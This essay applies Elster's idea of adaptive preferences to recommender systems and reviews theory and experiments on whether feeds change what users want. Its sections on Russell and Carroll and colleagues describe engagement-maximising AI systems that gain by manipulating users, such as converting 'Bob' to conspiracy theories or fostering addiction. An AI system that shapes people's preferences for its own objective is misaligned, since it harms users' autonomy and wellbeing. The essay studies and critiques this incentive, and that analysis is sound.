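# Adaptive preferences and recommender systems that shape what users want

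## Elster's sour grapes and the claim that platforms give users what they want

An adaptive preference is a want that a person forms by unintentionally adjusting to what seems attainable. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster gave the term this meaning in the early 1980s in a critique of utilitarianism, which he took to be the view that an arrangement is good to the extent that it satisfies people's wants. His example was the fox in the fable who cannot reach the grapes and concludes that they are sour. A preference here is a person's ranking of options by how much they want them, as distinct from a belief about the options or a single choice.

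Recommender systems, the software that selects and orders what platform users see, did not exist in their present form when Elster wrote. His critique is still relevant to them because the companies that run them also defend what they do by saying that they show people what they want. If recommenders help to form those wants, this defense is weaker, though how much weaker is disputed.

### How a recommender ranks items

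A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look at. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) describes four stages that turn them into a feed. Moderation removes or flags items that break the platform's rules. A fast filter then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that might interest the user. A ranking model predicts how the user will respond to each one and turns the predictions into a score. A last pass adjusts the order, for instance so that one author does not fill the top of the list. Slides from the ACM Europe Digital Humanism Summer School (2026) give much the same sequence.

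The score is a weighted sum. In a simplified formula that Brown reproduces, the probability of a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3, a share 10 and expected viewing time 4. The formula also subtracts points for probable fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait, the last with a weight of 10. For example, with invented numbers, the model might predict that a friend's holiday photograph has a 30% chance of a like, 5% of a comment, 1% of a share and 0.2 minutes of viewing. Its score is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.80 = 1.35. An angry political clip with a 10% chance of a like, 15% of a comment, 8% of a share and 0.5 minutes of viewing scores 3.35, and a 10% chance that it is clickbait reduces this to 2.35. The clip ranks above the photograph, although the user is three times as likely to like the photograph.

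Engagement is measured user activity, such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Companies use it as a proxy for larger aims, such as advertising revenue and users who keep coming back. Narayanan (2023), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that nobody has a good way to trace the effect of one post at one moment on these aims, whereas engagement gives feedback on every post. Companies sometimes replace a proxy that works badly. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, but clickbait thumbnails spread across the site, and YouTube switched to expected watch time.

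### The defence in its strongest form

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, gave a short version of the defence to a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, in a trial over whether social media platforms deliberately addict children. According to the Associated Press report *Mark Zuckerberg Quizzed on Kids' Instagram Use in Landmark Social Media Trial* (2026), he told the jury he assumes that when a product is valuable, people find it useful and so "will use it more". The Daily Journal reported that he also told the court that time spent is a "proxy" for whether users find the platform valuable. Fortune (2026) reported that in a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he spoke of making the products better for people "in ways that they want".

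Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. What people choose, when they could have chosen otherwise, shows what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference.
2. People are better off when they get more of what they want.
3. A recommender predicts what each user would choose and puts those items first.
4. So a recommender that predicts well makes its users better off.

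The argument that platforms give users what they want is better than its critics sometimes allow. Anyone who rejects people's choices as evidence of what they want has to propose another measure, and the obvious one, somebody else's view of what they ought to watch, has a poor record. Asking users directly is of limited use, since only a small fraction of them ever rate anything, and what they say can differ from what they do. Suppose subscribers to a video service say they want uplifting documentaries, but more of them cancel when the service supplies them. It would be odd to insist that they had wanted the documentaries all along. A subscription service also earns its money when people decide to keep paying, which is a more considered choice than a click.

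An engineer who works on a large commercial recommender has argued that the system already serves people's interests in a basic sense, because they would certainly rather have its recommendations than a random selection from the catalogue. This is hard to deny for most users of a film catalogue, but it sets a low bar. Some people try to switch off YouTube's recommendations because the recommendations keep them on the site longer than they want, so the relevant comparison for them is with no recommendations.

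### Misreading what users want

In the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked Zuckerberg whether people also tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg replied that he did not think that applied here. The question challenges the first premise, because if people use both valuable and addictive things more, heavy use does not show which kind they are using. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, had conceded part of the point a week earlier. He denied that people can be clinically addicted to social media but, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg questioned on Meta's under-13 users and usage goals*, accepted that there is "problematic use", in which people spend more time on Instagram than they feel good about.

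Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this worry in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. Their example is a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. To make the worry as general as possible, they assume a platform that aims only at its users' welfare and goes wrong only because it infers what users want from what they do.

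The model splits the user into an impulsive system 1, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a system 2, which looks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Each item is worth *v* on average to system 2 until system 2 is satiated, which happens with probability 1 − *q* after each item. Further items are then worth nothing to it. Viewing an item also means giving up *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. With probability *p*, an item appeals to system 1, and the user then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.

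Suppose *W* = 1, *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, so that system 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) = 5 items on average. If system 1 plays no part (*p* = 0), the user sees an average of five items, for a net gain of 15 − 5 = 10. If *p* = 0.9, the user sees a further *p*/(1 − *p*) = 9 items on average after having had enough, which brings the session to 14 items and the net gain down to 15 − 14 = 1. Engagement has almost tripled, while the benefit to the user has fallen by nine-tenths. At *p* = 0.92 the average session would be 16.5 items long and would leave the user worse off. System 2 foresees this and does not open the app, so engagement, which had risen steadily with *p*, drops to zero.

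If a platform in this model raises *q* by finding material that stays worthwhile for longer, sessions lengthen and users are happier. Kleinberg and colleagues compare such material to salad, which a host can safely refill. But the platform cannot tell from session length alone whether it is serving salad or chips. One could dispute the assumption that system 2's preferences are the person's true preferences, since someone who enjoys an idle hour of videos is not obviously making a mistake. Even so, the claim that platforms give users what they want depends on choices being reliable evidence of wants, so its defenders have to rule out cases like the guest's.

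Brown reaches a similar conclusion using second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have or act on. A user may want to watch one more clip but also want not to act on that desire. Behavioural signals record only the first desire. In *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want* (2022), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley introduces an article by Jonathan Stray, Luke Thorburn and Priyanjana Bengani and makes the general point that watching people's choices cannot tell us what they want or what is best for them.

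In *Like It or Not*, the philosophers Khosrowi and Beck (2026) direct the complaint at the whole research field. They argue that work on recommenders is usually presented as estimating preferences in order to recommend good items, which amounts to a moral justification that measures welfare by whether preferences are satisfied. But the field, they argue, has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and it relies on economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. This criticism applies to the second premise as well as the first, because even a correct reading of someone's preferences would leave open which of them matter to how well that person's life goes.

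A company could accept much of this criticism and still claim that it gives users what they want. It could run surveys, learn which kinds of content people regret, and put less weight on clicks. Each of these steps assumes that users have wants of their own that the company can measure more accurately.

### The fox and the grapes

Elster opens the third chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983) by asking why the satisfaction of individual wants should be the standard of justice and social choice when those wants may result from a process that settles the choice in advance. Suppose someone shuts the fox in the fable out of the vineyard. A utilitarian who counts satisfied wants finds no loss, because the fox thought the grapes were sour anyway. But the fox thinks they are sour because he is convinced that he cannot have them. Anyone who uses his preferences to justify shutting him out is citing an effect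 of the exclusion as a reason for it.

The preface to the 2016 edition divides the complaint into two. First, if wants adapt without limit, anything we do will satisfy them, so we cannot use their satisfaction to decide what to do. Second, it does not seem intuitively right to satisfy wants that were formed this way.

Elster works out the first point with the Industrial Revolution in his 1982 essay *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, an earlier statement of the argument. He supposes that people prefer pre-industrial society while they live in it but come to prefer industrial society once they live in that. A theory that uses only people's rankings can't settle which society is better. A theory that adds up amounts of satisfaction can, but it implies that people should have stayed as they were if industry raised their hopes faster than their incomes. Elster finds this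 unacceptable, because he thinks a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of contentment. He admits that he has no general criterion for an autonomous want, which is a real gap, and some philosophers have since argued that adapted preferences deserve weight of their own.

Elster distinguishes adaptation from character planning and precommitment. Character planning is his term for deliberately reshaping one's own desires, as Stoics and Buddhists advise. The character planner sees that he is frustrated, understands why, and acts on a second-order desire. The fox's desires change without his awareness, through something more like a drive to escape frustration. The results can also differ, because adaptation usually makes people think less of what they can't have, often by too much, while the planner tries to think better of what he has. In precommitment, people restrict their own options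 on purpose. Someone who marries partly to make leaving harder had the preference before the restriction, whereas in adaptation the restriction comes first and the preference follows.

Manipulation by other people is a separate case, and an important one for recommenders. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster argues that this benefit does not explain the contentment. He says the cause lies within the subjects, who adapt because constant frustration would be intolerable to them. Elster thinks we can condemn deliberately shaping another person's wants "out of hand" on grounds of autonomy.

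Adaptation is hardest to distinguish from learning, and Elster proposes a test for doing so. A farm labourer earns less than a factory worker but would rather stay in the countryside. He moves to the city anyway and comes to prefer it, perhaps because he has learned what city life is like, or perhaps only because he has become used to it. Elster suggests considering what would happen if he moved back. If he had only adapted, his old preference would return, whereas moving back would not by itself reverse a preference based on what he had learned. Elster calls preferences that survive the return informed, and says that ethics positively requires us to take account of them. Preferences that merely change with a person's location can't be used to decide where that person should live.

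Elster does not treat a lasting change of preference as proof of learning, because addiction, which he mentions only in passing, is also irreversible in some cases. People can also lose a learned preference in other ways. He adds a second, more tentative check, which is that a change in what is available should never reverse a strict preference between the same two options. For example, when the fox gives up on grapes, he should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries.

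### Altering what users want

On a platform, the test would work roughly like this. A user who never cared for short comic videos spends six months with a feed full of them and now ranks them above the long documentaries she used to watch. The feed is then removed for a while. If her old ranking returns, she had adapted to the feed. If the new one persists, she may have learned that she likes comedy, or she may have acquired a habit that she cannot easily drop. Measuring her current preferences more accurately would not distinguish these cases, because she may sincerely and stably prefer the videos, on reflection as well as on impulse, while the feed is there. Kleinberg and colleagues raise a different objection, because the party guest in their example wants the same things before and after the chips.

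Platforms can defend themselves with one of Elster's own arguments. He argues that if I want to do something, am free to do it, and know that I am also free not to, then necessity cannot have shaped my want. A user can close the app or search for a documentary, so those alternatives are open to her. But Elster concedes in the same passage that such a want may still come from "all other kinds of disreputable psychic mechanisms". The user is also less free than she appears if she can choose only among things she knows about, because the feed supplies most of what she knows about.

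Strictly, "adaptive preference" describes only some of what a recommender might do to its users. It fits someone who stops wanting what the feed never offers. A user whose tastes change because of how a company tuned its ranking is closer to Elster's case of manipulation, except that perhaps nobody at the company intended the change. A user who finds a new enthusiasm through a good recommendation has learned something and has no grounds for complaint. How common each case is depends partly on whether companies that train recommenders on engagement profit from changing users' tastes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell holds that they do, claiming that such systems make users more predictable.

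## Why a recommender might gain by changing its users

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell considers a social media algorithm that maximises clicks. He argues that changing users works better than just showing them things they already like to click on. If a user's behaviour is easy to predict, the algorithm can more reliably find items she will click on. Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the algorithm does best by making its users more extreme. Nobody at the company has to intend this, because training keeps whatever increases clicks, including recommendations that do so by changing the user. Russell writes as though this has already happened on a large scale, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the results.

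A platform might gain from making a user more predictable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a user likes football, cooking and politics, and the algorithm can't tell which of them she is in the mood for, so she clicks on 40% of what it shows her. If she cared only about politics, she would click on 80%. Suppose also that it takes 20 recommendations to narrow her interests in this way, and that she clicks on only 20% of those. The platform loses four clicks during the change, then gains 0.4 clicks per recommendation, so it makes up the loss after ten more.

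Russell proposes that safe AI should aim to satisfy human preferences and learn them from human behaviour. Later in the book he recognises that a machine with this aim might change people's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. So even a company that measured its users' preferences perfectly, instead of relying on a crude proxy such as clicks, could get a better score by changing them. Better surveys would not remove that incentive.

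### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell, express the argument mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They represent what a person wants with a reward function, which scores each thing the system might do, and they allow this function to change over time, partly in response to the system.

In their main example, the system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes them at first and scores the first exposure at −100. But that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later exposure at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state.

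The exposures add up to 0 over two steps (−100 + 100), 100 over three, and 800 over ten. As long as leaving Bob alone earns little or nothing, a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him and continuing the exposures. A system that considers only the next step would leave him alone unless he was already a conspiracy theorist, in which case it would keep him one.

Each score in these sums reflects Bob's preferences at that step. Carroll and colleagues point out that recommenders which maximise total engagement work in the same way, because each click reflects what the user wants when she clicks. From the second step onwards, the system gives Bob what he wants at the time, which fits the claim that platforms give users what they want. But the original Bob would not want to see conspiracy theories even if he became a conspiracy theorist, and the converted Bob would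 want to see them even if he stopped being one, so no policy is best according to both. By Elster's reversal test, Bob has adapted rather than learned, since his old preference returns once the system stops.

Giving Bob a stronger fixed objection would only delay the result. If he hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist so much that he scored the first exposure at −1,000, converting him would still produce a higher total score from the twelfth step. Carroll and colleagues also consider letting Bob increase his objection in proportion to how far ahead the system plans, but they reply that the converted Bob could then increase his scores in response, and so on without end. The deeper difficulty is that adding up the scores assumes we can compare the two Bobs' scores on a single scale, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

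They also prove a more general result. Suppose a person has two possible sets of preferences, and the system can move her from the first to the second but not back. If the system can earn more per step on average after the change than it could by leaving her preferences alone, then making the change is the best policy for any system that plans far enough ahead, because any loss from making the change occurs once and its share of the average shrinks as the number of steps grows. The theorem does not establish how far ahead is far enough, or whether the users of any actual platform become more profitable when their preferences change.

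### If the recommender does not plan ahead

Most recommenders have been myopic, meaning they maximise only the immediate response to the next item. The ranking formula in the previous section is myopic. Such a system doesn't take Bob's later clicks into account when it chooses what to show him now, so it has nothing to gain from converting him. If its recommendations change people, the change is a side effect. For example, a recommender that shows everyone the most popular items may make their tastes more alike, but it would show the same items even if it had no effect on them.

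Even in systems that plan ahead, the effect may be small. Changing what someone wants is difficult, and a recommender may gain much more by showing her what she already likes. Extreme political videos may get more clicks straight away, in which case a recommender would promote them whether or not they changed anyone. A viewer who discovers a new channel and then clicks on its other videos has become more predictable, but she may only have learned that the channel exists, which would change her beliefs without changing her preferences.

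Whether a platform's changes to its users are a side effect or the result of an incentive affects how closely its case resembles Elster's. He argued that rulers' benefit from contented subjects does not explain why the subjects are content. If Russell is right, the platform's benefit does explain why its users change, since training kept the recommendations that changed them because those changes brought extra clicks. If the changes are a side effect, the platform may still benefit, but that benefit does not explain why its users change.

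In the 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues do not rely on this distinction. They say that an objective creates an incentive to influence people if every policy that is best for the objective changes them, compared with what would have happened without the system. This definition includes some side effects. If a system's only objective were to act as randomly as possible, and random recommendations happened to change people's tastes, it would have an incentive to influence them in this sense, although it would gain nothing from the change. The broad definition suits someone who wants to prevent harm of either kind, but it includes incentives that are not the kind Russell describes.

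In reply to the objection about myopia, they argue that myopic systems can also influence people in harmful ways, and that planning further ahead sometimes helps. Their example is clickbait, which gets a better immediate response than ordinary news but leaves users disillusioned, so they respond less to whatever the system recommends next. A myopic system keeps choosing clickbait for users who still trust it. A long-horizon system, trained to maximise total engagement over many future steps, takes the later losses into account and chooses the news. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

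But no planning horizon is safe in general. A longer one makes new kinds of influence possible, since a system that plans only five steps ahead cannot discover a ten-step strategy. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender for which lengthening the horizon removes the incentive to show clickbait but introduces an incentive to make users addicted.

It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. In 2016 YouTube chose videos by how much they would add to watch time over the viewer's whole session. The system made one choice at a time, but the length of a session also depends on what it recommends later. When engineers retrain such a system on new data, its predictions reflect how sessions went under the previous version, and choosing the video with the best prediction improves on that version. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough,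 repeating this process leads to the same policy as long-horizon training. On a real platform, prediction errors, changing audiences and the filters around the ranking model may weaken the effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike made a related argument in 2020, that a myopic system can have hidden incentives which some training set-ups reveal.

The objection may also be weakening as companies change how they train their systems. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, describe long-horizon training as a growing trend, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. Like Evans and Kasirzadeh, who call the problem user tampering, they expect such training to create an incentive to manipulate users. They also give reasons for this incentive that do not depend on predictability. A platform may have more content for some tastes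 than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

### A simulation with adaptive users

In the 2022 paper, which Russell also co-wrote, Carroll and colleagues ask whether a company could predict how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it, and train the recommender to change them less. They tested their method on simulated users because the test required knowing users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people.

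Each user has a preference vector *u*, and each item has a vector *x*. An item's value to the user is the dot product *u* · *x*. In the experiments, both vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, so we can describe a preference by its direction in degrees. An item that points the same way as the user's preference has a value of 1, one 60° away has a value of 0.5, and one in the opposite direction has a value of −1.

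The user picks a given type of item with a probability proportional to its share of the feed multiplied by exp(β *u* · *x*), where β measures how consistently she picks what she likes. Suppose half the feed matches her preference perfectly and the other half is 60° away. She picks a matching item 62% of the time if β = 1, and 88% of the time if β = 4. Carroll and colleagues built Russell's point about predictability into the simulation by making β depend on the user's preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80° and another of 4 at 270°. All the users start with preferences near 130°, so a recommender gets more engagement if it can move them to 270°.

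Users' preferences change in response to what they see. A user expects future feeds to be like the current one, but with the most common types of item even more dominant. The simulation models this by cubing each type's share and rescaling the results to total 100%, so a feed with 60% of one type and 40% of another leads her to expect 77% and 23%. She then tends to move towards preferences that would give her more value from the items she expects, though she also gives her current preferences a lot of weight.

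This is close to Elster's mechanism, because the users come to want what they expect to be able to get. The match is imperfect because Carroll and colleagues adapted the rule from an economic theory in which people choose their own preferences, and deliberately choosing a more convenient taste is what Elster calls character planning. The equations fit both readings, since they do not represent whether the user is aware of the change. The simulation assumes that users adapt, so its results are not evidence that real users do.

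### Predicting and penalising the shifts

A real company knows what it showed people and what they picked, so Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network using only this kind of data. They trained it on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each and kept another 2,500 to check its predictions. The network estimates a user's preferences from her history, and the choice formula converts the estimate into a prediction of her next pick. To see how a new recommender would affect her, the researchers had it generate a feed, used the network to simulate her pick, added both to her history and repeated the process. The network predicted preferences almost as well as an exact calculation that used the true rules for how users change. Earlier simulations had assumed such rules were known.

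But the method needs a choice formula, because without one, a change in what someone picks could reflect either new preferences or a new way of choosing. So it relies on a version of the revealed preference assumption. It would count the party guest in the previous section, who keeps eating potato chips on impulse, as having a strong preference for chips.

To decide which changes to penalise, Carroll and colleagues choose two baselines that they consider fairly safe and treat large departures from them as suspect, without trying to define a bad change. One baseline is the user's initial preferences. The other is her natural preference shift, the change she would have undergone without the recommender. Ideally, this would be the shift of an imagined user who could take in all the available content and had full control over how her preferences developed. They approximate it with the preferences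 the actual user would have developed if she had seen random items.

Carroll and colleagues do not want a recommender that tries to keep its users the same, so they include the second baseline to allow for the ways people change anyway. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), which responds to the same worry about induced shifts, does examine keeping preferences stationary as an objective. Neither baseline distinguishes learning from manipulation. A user who finds a new enthusiasm through a good recommendation has also moved away from both baselines, so the penalty discourages that recommendation too.

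The penalised system maximises the sum of three equally weighted scores for each item the user picks: its value under her current preferences, her initial preferences and her natural preferences. An item she would like only after her preferences had changed therefore scores much lower than one she would have liked anyway.

Carroll and colleagues trained myopic and long-horizon systems with and without the penalty. The table shows total scores averaged over 1,000 simulated histories. The first column of scores shows ordinary engagement. Small differences in the sums are due to rounding.

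| System | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving users to a narrow range of preferences, far from where they started and from where they would have drifted naturally. Its scores in the middle columns are negative, which means that users would, on balance, have disliked what they ended up picking if the system had not changed their preferences. The myopic system moved users in the same direction but less strongly, which supports the claim that myopic systems can shift preferences too.

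The penalised long-horizon system has by far the highest sum, which is unsurprising because Carroll and colleagues trained it to maximise that sum. Its loss of engagement is more informative. Its engagement score of 5.28 is 30% below that of the long-horizon system without the penalty, and also below that of the ordinary myopic system, though they describe the loss as slight. A company that earns its money from advertising would have little commercial reason to accept this loss.

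These scores use the simulated users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues trained and scored the long-horizon systems with the neural network's estimates instead, the penalised system still scored much higher. But the estimated sum for the system without the penalty was 7.17, more than double the true figure of 3.36. A company that used this method might correctly identify the more manipulative of two systems and still badly underestimate how manipulative it was.

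The experiments used simulated users, who had to pick something at every step and could not leave. This removes an important check on a platform, since real people can close the app if they dislike what it recommends. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting is like this. The simulation shows that Russell's mechanism can work if users adapt and some preferences are more profitable than others. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often recommenders change people's preferences for the worse in practice.

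## What experiments on real platforms show

To find out whether a recommender changes what people want, researchers have to separate wants from what people see, believe and click on, all of which are easier to change. A user who watches more cookery videos because her feed contains more of them may have the same tastes as before. If the feed convinces her that burglary is rising, and she then wants the government to spend more on police, her ranking of policies has changed, but perhaps only because her belief about burglary has.

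In an ideal experiment, researchers would ask people how they rank the options and what they believe, randomly assign them to different feeds for some months, and ask again. They would then give everyone the same feed for a while and ask a third time, as Elster's reversal test requires. Each of the main experiments does part of this.

### Political views on X, Facebook and YouTube

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of recent posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, recruited active American users, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so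 the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the differences, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and people who kept the same one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues important to Republicans, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
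| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations to the right, roughly enough to take someone from the middle of the distribution to the 55th percentile. Switching it off moved them by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Sample size does not explain the contrast, since the switching-off comparison had three times as many participants. Neither change affected which party people identified with or how hostile they were to the other party.

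Gauthier and colleagues think the asymmetry arises partly from the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts by political activists and 58% fewer posts by news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. The researchers checked this in a smaller group who let them record both feeds. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. If this explanation is right, long-standing users of the algorithmic feed already followed such accounts, and still followed them after switching the algorithm off.

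The people who had chosen the chronological feed may also have differed from other users to begin with. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unrecorded traits, such as a desire for control, could contribute to it.

The asymmetry does not show that the new views count as learned under Elster's test, which requires them to survive a return to the old conditions. The researchers did not move the same people to the new feed and then back. Switching the new feed off also did not restore the old conditions, because people still followed the accounts they had added.

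The ranking of policy priorities is the outcome closest to a preference, and it did change. But someone who now puts crime first may just believe there is more of it, having read more activists and fewer reporters. People also took the final survey while still on their assigned feeds, so it can't show how long the new views lasted. The experiment did not test whether the users whose views changed became easier to predict, which matters for Russell's claim that recommenders profit from making people more extreme.

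In earlier experiments, during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Guess and colleagues reported in 2023 that these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but that their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. Those experiments only switched the algorithm off. We would expect this result if the algorithm had never changed anybody's views, but also if it had changed them and its influence persisted through the accounts people follow. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparable experiment that switches the algorithm on.

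The YouTube evidence is harder to explain in this way, because the researchers gave people new recommendations instead of taking old ones away. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a website that resembled YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a first video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations. Some participants got two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just watched, and the others got three. Across the four experiments, the researchers manipulated more than 130,000 recommendations for nearly 9,000 people.

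Compared with balanced recommendations, the slanted ones raised the share of liberal videos that liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the share that conservatives chose by 12 points. But Liu and colleagues calculate that the change in options alone would have shifted the choices of people picking at random by about 12 points. We therefore can't tell from shifts of this size whether anyone's tastes had changed.

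Policy attitudes hardly changed. In most comparisons the researchers found no significant effect, and the exceptions were small, at 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The videos could still persuade some people, since moderates' views did respond to whether their first video was liberal or conservative. In the fourth experiment, the researchers showed some people increasingly extreme videos, again with limited effects. Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say that algorithms polarise people.

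That seems fair for the claim that a slanted feed quickly radicalises large numbers of people. It is less clear for gradual change, because the average session lasted 23 minutes and the researchers surveyed people immediately afterwards. The recommendations also followed a fixed rule, whereas the system Russell worries about learns from each user's responses which recommendations will pay off later. The X experiment, published a year after the YouTube paper, partly meets the burden of proof for a change in policy views, but not for polarisation.

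### A bedtime reminder that kept people awake

Experiments that record only behaviour can find large and lasting changes, but it is often hard to tell whether the user or the recommender has changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports an example from one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., it ranked these videos higher for a randomly chosen tenth of its users, until each user had received one.

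Late-night use in this group was 14.75% higher than in the control group during the campaign, and total use was 2.18% higher. The difference in total use lasted about six weeks after the campaign. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Only 18% of the group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. A typical user's feed contains about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been underestimating some users' interest in celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it had little data to correct the estimate. The campaign made it show them one, and when the users responded, it updated its estimate of what they liked. If they are right, the users may have wanted the same things all along, and the recommender had become better at finding them.

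Several results support this explanation. After the campaign, the recommender gave more space to categories that fans of celebrity videos had already tended to watch, such as games and anime. Users also became more likely to watch what it recommended, but this increase was spread across categories with no clear relation to celebrity content. If advertising had caused the increase, it should have been concentrated in celebrity content. Users watched live streams, which the short-video recommender does not select, as much as before.

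Two findings leave room for other explanations. Celebrity entertainment's share of the feed rose by only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, compared with 3.9% for games, which would be odd if the system had discovered a hidden demand for celebrities. Late-night use also stayed up after total use had returned to normal, which could mean that some people had got into the habit of staying up late. Luo and colleagues reply that a habit would repeat people's old viewing patterns instead of changing the mix of what they watch, but people may well watch different things late at night.

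Even if their explanation is right, users may not have got what they would want on reflection. The platform ran the campaign because it regarded late-night viewing as unhealthy, and the researchers had no survey data on whether users were glad they stayed up. A hidden demand for celebrity videos in the middle of the night could be like the party guest's demand for potato chips.

### Better recommendations at Netflix

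Netflix provides some of the best evidence for the platforms' side. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), Aridor, Chou and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix during the project, analysed an experiment on more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as engineers released it.

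The improved recommender moved viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly to other titles in the more popular half. The least popular half gained almost nothing. A standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squares of each title's share, fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays. Subscribers watched for 0.37% longer and played 1.2% more distinct titles.

Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which each subscriber's tastes are fixed. A recommender with little information about a less popular title recommends a hit instead, and a better recommender needs less information to identify who would like the less popular title. On this view the system is discovering preferences, as the platforms claim. But the experiment did not test the assumption that tastes are fixed. If the new recommendations had gradually led people to like moderately popular dramas,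 the viewing figures could have looked the same.

Ratings provide a partial check on whether people liked what they found. Subscribers gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings in total, although the proportion of plays that received one fell slightly. Aridor and colleagues suggest that the improved system led people to watch a few extra titles that they cared less about, which would lower that proportion without making their other choices worse. Since both groups had a mature Netflix recommender, the comparison can't show how years of recommendations had already affected their tastes.

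### What users say they want

Asking people directly gets closer to their preferences than counting plays does. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

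Users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its choices of political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political posts it chose were also considerably angrier. Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site, so at least for politics, more engagement did not mean people saw more of what they said they wanted.

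A later study of X suggests one reason. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared 715 users' stated values, such as tradition and caring for others, with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their own values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values. Their replies matched their values less closely, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with theirs. Since X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, the algorithm may show people more of the kinds of posts they argue with. Epstein and colleagues stress that an experiment is needed to confirm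 this, and only 149 participants supplied usable data on their own engagement.

Both studies found a gap between behaviour and stated wants, but each measured people's wants at only one time, so neither can show whether the feed had changed them. Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological posts are not a neutral comparison, because the algorithm influences whom people follow. The match between users' values and the accounts they follow could arise because people choose like-minded accounts or because those accounts have influenced them.

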